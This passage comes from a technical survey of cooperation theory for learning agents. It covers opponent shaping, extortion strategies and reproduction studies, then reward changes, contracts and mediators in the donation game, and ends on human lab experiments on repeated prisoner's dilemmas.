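Repeating the game changes this. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects, while agent 2 cooperates with probability y each round. If only average payoffs matter, agent 1 cooperates in a fraction q + (p − q)y of rounds, and the slope of agent 2's payoff in y is 3(p − q) − 1. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate only if p − q is above c/b, or 1/3, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's population. With p, q and y all at 1/2 and η = 0.2, agent 1's slopes are as follows.

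| Agent 1's chance of cooperating | Naive term | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, after the partner cooperates | −0.5 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| q, after the partner defects | −0.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

A naive agent 1 lowers both probabilities because cooperating costs it something now. Agent 2 lowers y as well, and the pair ends in mutual defection. A LOLA agent raises p and lowers q, which is a move towards tit-for-tat. Once the gap between them exceeds 1/3, agent 2 starts to cooperate. (The step size matters. If η were below 1/6, agent 1 would lower p again after its partner had learned to cooperate fully.)

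Foerster and colleagues' game is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with a constant subtracted from every payoff. With that constant added back, full cooperation gives each player 1 per round. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners.

An agent also earned more by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two its partner used. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent earned 0.72 and a naive learner earned 0.01. Against a LOLA agent, a LOLA agent earned 0.96 and a naive learner earned 0.46. Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order version that assumes its partner uses LOLA, but it earned only 0.83 against an ordinary LOLA agent. These results suggest that LOLA could be an equilibrium among learning rules of this type,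 but they did not prove it.

The exact update also requires a lot of information, including the partner's policy and payoffs. In the Coins game, when LOLA agents could read their partner's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. Agents that ignored colour would get 50%.

### Stability and consistency

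LOLA can also make both agents worse off. Suppose two fishers choose catches x and y, and the first earns 2x − (x + y)² while the second earns 2y − (x + y)². Naive learners settle at a total catch of 1, and each earns 0 if they split it equally. With η = 0.1, two LOLA agents settle at a total of 1.25 and lose about 0.31 each. Each takes more because it expects the other to cut back in response, but neither cuts back.

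Letcher, Foerster and colleagues designed Stable Opponent Shaping (2019) to prevent such failures. It scales back the shaping term where it would pull learners away from a resting point. Besides the local convergence result mentioned earlier, they proved that learners almost never end at a *strict saddle*, a resting point from which some small disturbances grow. Neither result concerns how good the resting point is. By this standard, the resting point to protect in the fishing example is the total catch of 1, even though halving the catch would earn each fisher 1/4.

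LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes that the other is a naive learner. A second-order agent assumes that its partner uses ordinary LOLA, so two second-order agents are also wrong about each other, and the same problem recurs at every higher level. In 2022, Willi, Letcher and colleagues proposed COLA, which looks for a pair of update rules that are each correct about the other. It represents both rules with a neural network and trains the network until they satisfy this condition. Willi and colleagues also proved that even consistent rules can lead learners away from stable resting points, so consistency alone does not remove LOLA's instability.

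### From extortion to cooperation

Another line of theory starts with how a shaper affects a partner who only adapts. In 2012, Press and Dyson discovered the zero-determinant strategies mentioned earlier, which are named for a determinant that they set to zero. Some of these, called *extortion* strategies, ensure that the shaper's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the partner's.

The earlier example, in which a player earns twice as much as its partner, is one of these. The extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the extorter earns 3y − 5y/7 = 16y/7 and the partner earns 15y/7 − y = 8y/7. The partner's payoff rises with y, so a partner that learns from its own payoffs will learn to cooperate unconditionally. To earn a larger multiple of the partner's payoff,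 the extorter lowers its probability from 5/7 towards 1/3, where the partner gains nothing by cooperating.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains in three steps how this could end in mutual cooperation. It distinguishes naive learners, which update after every episode of play, from *learning-aware* agents, which maximize their payoff over many episodes and so observe how their behaviour changes the partner.

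1. A learning-aware agent facing naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts out always defecting.
2. Two agents that have learned extortion then meet and learn from each other, and their strategies become cooperative.
3. In a pool that contains both kinds of agent, both pressures act at once. Naive partners make extortion more profitable than defection, while learning-aware partners make cooperation more profitable than extortion.

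The numbers above help explain the second step, which is the surprising one. Two of the 5/7 extorters soon stop cooperating and earn 0, because neither cooperates after a defection. But an extra cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's chance of cooperating by 5/7, which adds about 2.1 to the player's expected payoff. Each extorter therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

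Meulemans and colleagues tested the account in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, using agents that remembered one round and learned by following the exact gradient of their expected payoffs. Over 32 runs, pools that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while pools of only learning-aware agents kept defecting. Without naive partners, no agent visibly learns during a series of episodes, so the agents cannot find out how their behaviour could change a partner. Meulemans and colleagues also report that universal defection is not a Nash equilibrium in the mixed pool, because a learning-aware agent can do better by extorting the naive ones.

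The same account explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If it looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, who is also a shaper, and both pressures are present. If it looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner differs greatly from the real partner, and only the incentive to extort remains. In experiments, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked few steps ahead, but earned little when they looked many steps ahead because each tried to extort the other. Adding the ordinary naive slope to the update improved their payoffs.

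Meulemans and colleagues prove a theorem about their learning algorithm, COALA-PG. A naive partner usually averages its experience over a batch of B games before updating, so one move shifts the partner's update by only about 1/B, but that shift then affects all B games. The theorem gives an estimate of the learning-aware agent's slope that accounts for both effects correctly on average. An agent that uses this estimate moves in the right direction for shaping naive partners. The theorem does not establish where two such agents end up, so the evidence for the second and third steps comes from simulations.

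### Shaping without special machinery

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents need to be divided into naive and learning-aware ones. They trained neural networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a game, even though its parameters change only between games. It can therefore act as a naive learner on a short timescale and as a shaper on a long one.

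Each game lasted 100 rounds and had the payoffs of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with one-round memory, whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. Weis and colleagues used two training methods, a standard actor-critic method and a new one based on prediction, and ran ten seeds.

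| Training conditions | Result with both methods |
|---|---|
| Learning agents and random fixed strategies, unlabelled | cooperation |
| The same mix, but each agent is told about its partner | defection |
| Learning agents only | defection |

Weis and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify a partner and switch to the best reply within a game. They then froze one of these agents and trained a newcomer against it. The newcomer learned to extort the frozen agent, earning about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and 1.25 with the actor-critic method, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Two extorters trained against each other moved towards cooperation, although some of the actor-critic pairs later returned to defection.

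The fixed length of the games allows another explanation. When two players know each other to be selfish, backward induction leads both to defect, and the agents did learn to defect when they had labels or met only each other. In the mixed pool, an agent's partner might be a fixed strategy resembling tit-for-tat, and as noted earlier, this uncertainty can sustain cooperation even when players know when the game will end. The pool may therefore have produced cooperation partly by making it an equilibrium. Weis and colleagues regard 100 rounds as long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. Repeating the experiment with a random stopping time would help separate the two explanations.

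### A weaker kind of equilibrium

Weis and colleagues also prove results about the predictive method, in which each agent trains a model to predict whole histories of play, including its own moves. When choosing a move, the agent starts from the model's prediction of what it will do and shifts probability towards moves with higher predicted payoffs. It then retrains the model on the resulting games. A *predictive equilibrium* is a state in which no agent can improve its model's predictions, given the games that everyone's current models produce.

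The proof that such a state exists, at least locally, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If the models' parameters stay in a bounded, convex set and the slope of the prediction error changes continuously, a training step is a continuous map from that set into itself. The theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one point unchanged, where small changes no longer improve any model. A second proof covers agents that randomize over models. Neither proof shows that training reaches an equilibrium, or that the agents cooperate there.

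If the models also predict play perfectly, the state corresponds to what Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues had called a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. It differs from a Nash equilibrium in what each player must be right about:

| | Nash equilibrium | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's strategy is a best reply to | the partner's actual strategy | the player's own model of the game and partner |
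| Beliefs about moves that nobody makes | play no part, because the partner's real response decides | can be wrong |
| Partner's behaviour | independent of the move the player is now choosing | may depend on that move, according to the model |

The single-round donation game shows how much a subjective embedded equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each agent's model predicts that the partner will make the same move as the agent. Cooperating then appears worth 2 and defecting 0, so both cooperate. Each model predicts the outcome correctly, and since neither agent defects, neither sees evidence against its model. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that defected while its partner cooperated would get 3 instead of 2.

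The definition also admits many other outcomes. The proof that links the two concepts sets the model's untested predictions to the worst possible payoff. Two players can then be stuck in mutual defection, or one can cooperate in every round while the other cooperates in every second one. Like the folk theorem, the definition doesn't explain why agents end up at a cooperative equilibrium. If agents experimented occasionally, they would narrow the range of outcomes by exposing false beliefs, including the belief that supports cooperation in the single-round game.

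### How well the experiments reproduce

Because much of the evidence comes from experiments, it matters whether other teams can repeat them. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-ran earlier methods before comparing them with its own. These included LOLA and COALA-PG; M-FOS and SHAPER, which learn by trial and error how to shape a partner over many episodes; and LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which use estimates of how much the partner values each move.

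| Method and experiment | Game | Target | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, exact version | prisoner's dilemma | −1.06 in the original paper | −1.04 | match |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | prisoner's dilemma | −0.51 ± 0.1 | −0.48 and −0.47 | pass |
| COALA-PG against naive learners | prisoner's dilemma | at least 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | pass |
| COALA-PG in a mixed pool | prisoner's dilemma | recovery score of at least 0.5 | 0.035 | fail |
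| SHAPER | prisoner's dilemma | 3.15 | 2.97 | fail |
| LOQA | prisoner's dilemma | 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with the released code's | fail |
| Advantage Alignment | prisoner's dilemma | learned policy matches the paper's | 0 of 6 seeds | fail |
| M-FOS, two shapers together | Coins | 2 of 3 seeds | 1 of 3 | fail |

Lee and colleagues also reproduced the results they checked from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a later refinement of LOLA.

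The most important failure to reproduce here is COALA-PG's result in the mixed pool, because that experiment used neural networks to test whether mutual extortion ends in cooperation. The first step, extorting naive learners, did reproduce. The checks did not cover the simpler result with exact slopes or the 2026 experiment by Weis and colleagues, whose team overlaps with COALA-PG's. The full three-step account therefore still lacks independent confirmation.

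This is one team's reproduction, though, and most checks used only two or three seeds. No code was available for COALA-PG or for Advantage Alignment's prisoner's dilemma experiment, so Lee and colleagues reconstructed both, and an error in the reconstruction could explain a failure. SHAPER narrowly missed a threshold that Lee and colleagues set for a shorter format, rather than a figure from its own paper. They wrote down the pass rules before running the checks, which makes it less likely that they chose rules to favour their own method.

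### Shaping between language models

Large language models can also shape each other's learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2, a small open model with two billion parameters. The naive learner saw the last round's moves and updated after each 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of all past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, by which time the naive learner had updated several times.

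| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation raised | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated less and less while its partner kept cooperating. The partner's initial inclination to cooperate hardly affected this result. A naive learner given a summary of past play did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's longer learning horizon mattered.

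This goes beyond extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, where the extorted player keeps cooperating because it still earns more than it would from mutual defection. Here the partner earned 0.10, although it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so the shaper must have exploited weaknesses in how its partner learned.

Garcia Segura and colleagues found that shaping produced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only after they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation. They did not need to change the reward in the stag hunt, where fear is the only obstacle. Their experiments paired a shaper with a naive learner, so the results apply to the first step of the extortion account, not to what happens when two shapers meet. Each move was also limited to a single token, so the agents could not make promises or negotiate.

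### Exploitation

One objection to opponent shaping is that an agent can use it to exploit others as well as to bring about cooperation.

Extortion sometimes leaves a naive partner better off than mutual defection would. The 5/7 extorter's partner earns 8/7 per round instead of 0. In a simplified Cleanup game, Meulemans and colleagues found that naive learners earned more with a COALA-PG partner than with agents trained by the other methods they compared. But the partner was not better off in the case of the language models, or with the update rule that Lee and colleagues discovered by training a network to choose an agent's updates. In their prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing the discovered rule averaged 0.90 per round, slightly less than the 1 that mutual defection pays. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and the shaper in 16%.

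Letting every agent shape the others' learning doesn't reliably replace exploitation with cooperation. Two copies of the discovered rule cooperated in 93% of rounds, but shapers of different designs often didn't cooperate. Mutual cooperation in Lee and colleagues' tournament gave each agent a reward of 3, but M-FOS and SHAPER got only about 1.4 each when they met, and LOLA and a version of its proximal successor did about as badly. Both pairs were much closer to mutual defection than to cooperation. Agents from different developers would probably face the same problem, so cooperation between copies is weak evidence about how a method will do once it is deployed.

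Developers can also train a shaper against opponents that try to exploit it. Lee and colleagues did this and cut their rule's exploitability in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, from 0.376 to 0.144. They measured this against exploiters they had trained, and a stronger exploiter might do better. Foerster and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation for LOLA, whose resistance to exploitation they had tested only against other slope-following rules.

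An agent can have proven protection against exploitation if it gives up some adaptability. Over a long game without mistakes, a fixed tit-for-tat player earns almost exactly what its partner does, so a shaper gains nothing by exploiting it and does best by cooperating. A learner that keeps adapting has no such guarantee in general. The impossibility results showed that no such learner can both protect itself fully against defectors and ensure cooperation with every forgiving partner.

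## What can be proved when payoffs are changed or agreements are binding?

In the previous sections, the agents' payoffs were fixed. If a designer can change what the agents want, or let them make binding agreements, cooperation becomes much easier to prove, often without any assumption about patience or learning. It is harder to explain why a selfish agent would accept the change.

### Caring about the partner's payoff

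Suppose each player in the single-round donation game weights its partner's payoff w times as much as its own. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, which is worth 3w to the player. Cooperating is the better move, whatever the partner does, if w exceeds c/b, or 1/3.

The changed preferences also make cooperation easy to learn. The slope of a player's payoff in its own probability of cooperating was −1 in the original game and is now 3w − 1. With w = 1/2 the slope is positive, so if both players have the changed preferences and learn by following the slope, they are guaranteed to converge to mutual cooperation from any starting point.

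A smaller weight can still help if the game is repeated. Grim trigger sustains cooperation if δ is at least (c − wb)/(b − wc). When b = 3c, raising w from 0 to 0.2 lowers this threshold from 1/3 to 1/7.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) turned the idea into a measure for any game. It adds α times everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The *selfishness level* is the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium without randomization maximizes the total. In the donation game, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 and reduces the total from 4 to 2, so the level is 1/2, the gain divided by the loss. This is the earlier threshold on a different scale, because the total includes the player's own payoff.

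| What each player maximizes | Threshold | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| own payoff + w × partner's payoff | c/b | 1/3 |
| own payoff + α × total payoff | c/(b − c) | 1/2 |
| (1 − τ) × own payoff + τ × partner's payoff | c/(b + c) | 1/4 |

The last row can also describe a real transfer, in which each player commits to giving the other a share τ of their earnings. Willis and co-authors have studied the smallest transfers that resolve a dilemma. In this game, a share of just over a quarter is enough. If both players cooperate, the transfers cancel and each still gets 2.

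Adding players can lower or raise the selfishness level, depending on the game. If each cooperator gives up c to give b to every other player, the level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). When b = 3c, it falls from 1/2 with two players to 1/5 with three. In a public goods game that doubles the contributions and divides them equally, the level rises from 0 with two players to 1/2 with four, and it approaches 1 in very large groups.

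For some games, including a standard model of the tragedy of the commons, Apt and Schäfer found that the level is infinite. The two fishers from the previous section, who earn 2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)² from catches x and y, illustrate why. Their joint payoff from a total catch of X is 2X − 2X², which is greatest at X = 1/2. Near that point, a slightly larger catch hardly changes the joint payoff but clearly benefits whoever takes it, so each fisher still wants to take a little more, however large α is. This may not matter much in practice. The total catch settles at (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), which is 1 for selfish fishers and falls to 2/3 with α = 1, where the two earn 89% of the best joint payoff. With α = 10 they earn more than 99% of it.

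A low selfishness level can also be misleading, because it requires only that one equilibrium be good. The stag hunt has a level of 0 because hunting together is already an equilibrium, but players may still end up in the worse equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 3, R = 4, P = 1, S = 0), w must exceed 1/2 for cooperating to be the better move whatever the partner does.

### Who would choose such preferences?

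In that stag hunt, a selfish owner has a good reason to deploy an agent that cares about its partner. If one agent has w above 1/2, it will cooperate whatever its partner does. A selfish partner then does best by cooperating too, and both get 4 instead of the 1 they might otherwise have got.

In the donation game, a caring agent with w = 1/2 always cooperates and a selfish agent always defects, so the selfish agent would exploit the caring one. Two owners who each choose one of these agents therefore face the same donation game that their agents were meant to solve.

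An owner could avoid this by making the agent care only about partners that care in return, but the agent would then need a way to check whether they do. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that a single defector can bring down a group of prosocial agents. They suggest that software agents might inspect each other's code before working together.

Altruism can also do harm outside social dilemmas. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Caragiannis and co-authors that similar preferences can make outcomes worse in some congestion games, where each player's best route depends on the routes others choose.

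### Fairness, gifts and learned rewards

Several methods for learning agents change rewards in more elaborate ways. The evidence for most of them is experimental.

*Inequity aversion*, which Hughes and colleagues applied to these learners, subtracts a penalty when two agents' rewards differ. An agent that earns less than its partner loses α times the difference (this α is unrelated to the selfishness level), and one that earns more loses β times the difference. In the donation game, a lone defector earns 4 more than its partner, so its payoff becomes 3 − 4β, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if β exceeds 1/4. But the lone cooperator's payoff also falls, from −1 to −1 − 4α. Inequity aversion can therefore remove greed from the game, but it makes fear worse and leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium.

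With *gifting*, an agent can give some of its reward to another. In a single round, an unconditional gift only lowers the giver's reward. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) cites a result by Wang and colleagues that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, and uses gifting only as an experimental baseline. Gifts can still affect what a partner learns. If an agent that always defects gives a learner 1.1 after each cooperative move, the learner gains 0.1 by cooperating instead of losing 1, and the giver keeps 1.9 of the 3 it receives.

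LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents, trains agents to choose such rewards. A simpler method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. Under mutual cooperation each agent then gets R + 2x, while a lone defector gets T − x and a lone cooperator gets S + x, according to the payoff table in Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. Tokens worth 1 are just enough in the donation game. They no longer work if every payoff in the game is multiplied by ten, because a lone defector then gets 29 and each agent gets only 22 under mutual cooperation.

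A weight on the partner's payoff does not have this problem, because Apt and Schäfer proved that the selfishness level stays the same when all payoffs are rescaled or shifted. Altmann and colleagues designed an incentive scheme called DRIVE with the same advantage. After each round, it adjusts rewards as follows:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
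2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.
3. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it sent.

If a defector reports a reward of 3 to a victim that has averaged −1, the difference is −4. The defector's reward becomes −1 and the victim's becomes 3, so they have swapped payoffs. Altmann and colleagues proved that this exchange makes cooperation dominant in every two-player prisoner's dilemma, even if the environment rescales or shifts both players' rewards in the same way.

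The proof assumes that the victim's average has already fallen to its payoff from being exploited. But after a long period of cooperation, that average is still close to 2. The difference is then about −1, and a player who defects once gets almost exactly 2, the same as for cooperating. The incentive not to start defecting is therefore much weaker than the theorem suggests. Altmann and colleagues also say they have not proved that learning converges.

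The experiments tested each method 20 times in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in Harvest with twelve. With fixed rewards, MATE did about as well as DRIVE in Coins and slightly better in Harvest. The sizes of the rewards were then varied during training in four ways, such as a steady rise or a gradual decay. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to 0. MATE's cooperation fell in every case but one, and LIO maintained its level only in four-player Coins.

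The agents trained with inequity aversion also did poorly, but the comparison is unfair to them in the prisoner's dilemma. Altmann and colleagues set β to 0.05, but with their payoffs for that game, β must exceed 1/3 before a player stops gaining by exploiting a cooperator.

DRIVE also depends on honest reports. A defector that does not report its payoff of 3 avoids the adjustment. Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding the report brings no stable advantage, and in the donation game it does work only until the partner learns to defect. But cooperation fails in the same way without DRIVE, so a selfish agent would follow the procedure only if something forced it to.

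### A contract in the donation game

A contract is a binding agreement that transfers payoff between players depending on their actions. Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 0 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1, the cost of cooperating, would make cooperating the better choice, even in a single round between strangers. The contract also protects against exploitation, since someone who cooperates with a persistent defector gains 0.5 per round. Unlike changed preferences, the contract gives selfish players a reason to accept it, because each expects 2 with it and 0 without it.

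All of this requires somebody to observe the moves and collect the payment. Suppose the enforcer catches a defector with probability q and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability e. A payment of f then deters defection if

$$(q-e)\,f > c$$

If the enforcer catches 80% of defections and wrongly fines 10% of cooperators, a fine of 1.5 is barely enough to deter defection, since (0.8 − 0.1) × 1.5 = 1.05. Less accurate enforcement requires larger fines, which players may eventually be unable to pay.

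### When every equilibrium is efficient

The theorem by Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell extends this to stochastic games. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the payments in the contract are binding; otherwise, everyone plays the original game. Every subgame perfect equilibrium maximizes the total payoff if agents observe the whole state, contracts can depend on everything relevant that happens, and the set of possible contracts is rich enough.

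The argument is easiest to follow with two players:

1. Take a plan that maximizes the total payoff. The proposer can write a contract that fines any departure from this plan by more than the departure could gain.
2. The proposer can add a payment at signing that leaves the other player very slightly better off than without a contract. The other player then accepts.
3. The proposer keeps the rest of the total. If players were heading for an outcome with a smaller total, the proposer could do better by offering this contract instead, so that outcome was not an equilibrium.

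This result is much stronger than the folk theorem, but the gains can be divided very unequally. In the single-round donation game, the proposer can charge the other player 2 for signing, because that player would get 0 without a contract. Both then cooperate, leaving the proposer with 4 and the other player with 0. Choosing the proposer by a coin toss would equalize the expected payoffs but not the actual ones.

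Efficiency also depends on who may propose. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example in which the result fails once two agents can propose.

The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds a proof that richer sets of contracts still lead to higher welfare when agents see only part of the state, although the outcome need not be the best possible. Haupt and colleagues also tested contracts with learning agents in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. The theorem assumes that agents already know what each contract is worth. Learning agents have to find this out by trying contracts, so Haupt and colleagues developed a training method to help them.

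### Promises that one player makes alone

Without a joint agreement, each player can still make a binding promise to reward the other for cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues report a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that such one-sided promises do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The problem appears in the running example if the temptation payoff rises from 3 to 3.5. Suppose Ann and Bob each promise the other 1.5 for cooperating, which makes cooperation an equilibrium that pays them 2 each. Ann can do better by instead committing to pay Bob slightly more than 1 if he cooperates while she defects, and a very large sum if she cooperates. The large sum ensures that she will defect. Bob's best reply is still to cooperate, because Ann's payment slightly more than covers what he loses by cooperating. Ann gets almost 2.5. Bob could do the same to her, but they cannot both succeed.

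The donation game is a borderline case. With a temptation payoff of 3, Ann's trick would earn her just under 2, so she has no reason to try it. Cooperation can survive if both players promise exactly 1. But those promises leave each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so a learner would have no incentive to choose one over the other.

A contract that needs both signatures avoids the problem, since Ann cannot change the terms without Bob's consent.

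### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that uses a publicly known rule to play for anyone who chooses to delegate their move to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators in 2009.

In the donation game, a suitable rule is to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

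| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 2 if the partner also delegates. A player who delegates never gets less than 0. Tit-for-tat could lose 1 to a persistent defector, but the mediator avoids this loss because it acts only after it knows who has delegated.

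Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate. But if a share m of a large population delegates, delegating earns 2m more than defecting and 2m + 1 more than cooperating directly. Under replicator dynamics, delegation therefore takes over whenever some players use it at the start.

The mediator works without payments or repeated play, but the players must trust it and give it the power to make moves for them that they cannot later take back.

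### One theorem for four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues prove the same result for repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. In any one-shot game with finitely many moves, if every player strictly prefers a combination of moves to one of the game's Nash equilibria, each of these four mechanisms can produce the preferred payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, play must also be likely enough to continue.

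The proof uses grim-trigger reasoning for all four. Players follow the preferred plan, and if anyone deviates, they switch to the original equilibrium. In the donation game, the plan is mutual cooperation and the original equilibrium is mutual defection.

- **Repetition:** players use grim trigger.
- **Reputation:** every player starts with a good label and loses it permanently by defecting against a good partner. Two good players cooperate, and all other pairs defect.
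- **Mediation:** players propose mediators and vote on them. Everyone proposes and approves the rule described above, delegates if it wins, and otherwise defects.
- **Contracts:** players again propose and vote. The winning contract entitles each player who follows the plan to a large payment from every other player. If everyone follows it, the payments cancel.

(The published rule for reputation has a small slip. It tells a player with a bad label to cooperate with good partners, who will defect. Since a bad label is permanent, that player would do better to defect as well, and the proof works once it does.)

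Reputation requires an unusual amount of information. To judge whether a past defection was justified, a player must know the label the defector's partner had at the time, which depends on that partner's earlier games, and so on back to the start. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for players who see only their current partner's past games, in which cooperation is a Nash equilibrium but the threats that sustain it may not be credible.

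Like the folk theorem, this is only an existence guarantee. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all the mechanisms. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every equilibrium with contracts is efficient, but they used a different procedure. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, all players must approve a contract simultaneously. If Bob is going to reject everything, Ann loses nothing by rejecting everything too. In the two-player version of Christoffersen and colleagues' procedure, Ann proposes a contract and only Bob decides whether to accept it, so he cannot justify rejecting it by expecting her to reject it too.

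The theorem also treats as equal four mechanisms that give quite different incentives once they are in place:

| Mechanism | Condition in the donation game | Incentive to cooperate | Most a player can lose to a persistent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (grim trigger) | δ at least 1/3 | only if the partner is expected to cooperate too | 1 in total |
| Reputation with full history | δ at least 1/3 | only if good partners are expected to cooperate too | 1 in total |
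| Mediation | a trusted mediator | delegating is never worse than defecting | nothing |
| Signed contract (payment of 1.5) | accurate enforcement | cooperating is always better | nothing |

This may partly explain why language models cooperated much more under contracts and mediation than under reputation in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments.

Unlike the other three mechanisms, contracts also require players to be able to transfer something that both value in the same way. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an object with sentimental value, which fails this requirement because it is worth less to anyone who receives it than to its owner.

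### What a contract cannot see

Real contracts don't cover every aspect of behavior. Suppose a player in the donation game can cooperate with full effort, which costs 1 and gives the partner 3, or with little effort, which costs 0.5 and gives the partner 1. The enforcer can tell cooperation from defection but can't observe effort. Making defectors pay 1.5 still stops players from defecting, but each cooperates with little effort. They earn 0.5 each instead of the 2 they would earn with full effort, and raising the payment does not change this.

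Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They group together situations that a contract cannot distinguish, and assume that every contract leaves some chance of a situation where no welfare-maximizing outcome is an equilibrium for selfish players. Expected welfare then falls short of the maximum under every contract. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the theorem's interest depends on the cases in which the assumption holds. Hidden effort is a convincing example. The assumption fails if contracts can cover everything that matters, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem.

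When a contract rules out defection but not little effort, prosocial preferences can lead players to choose full effort. Compared with little effort, full effort lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 2, so a weight above 1/4 on the partner's payoff is enough. Without the contract, the weight would have to exceed 1/3 to prevent defection as well. The two approaches therefore work better together than either does alone, at least for weights between 1/4 and 1/3.

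Huang and colleagues tested language models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. Under enforced contracts, models with selfish instructions averaged 39% on a measure of efficiency, and models told to maximize the group's total scored almost 100%. The second group did just as well without a contract. Their high score follows almost directly from their instructions, so the selfish models' low score is more informative. Under enforced contracts, the gap between the two groups was 60 percentage points when effort was hidden. In the ordinary game, where the contract could cover every move, the gap was 16 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

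## Which findings about people must a theory reproduce?

The theory that Mu and colleagues called for has to cover people as well as algorithms. The largest body of evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which economists paid people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from 15 papers on these experiments, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Participants knew the chance δ that a game would continue after each round. When a game ended, they started another, usually with a different partner, so they could learn from experience.

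### The effect of practice

The running example is the game Roth and Murnighan used in a 1978 experiment, with the payoffs rescaled. Their participants played only one repeated game at each value of δ, against a programmed opponent. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the newer data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of this game after some practice.

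| Chance of another round (δ) | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate almost as often in short games as in long ones. By the fifteenth game, the cooperation rates differ by 61 percentage points, because people have learned to defect when play will probably end soon and to cooperate when it will probably continue.

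### How much trust cooperation needs

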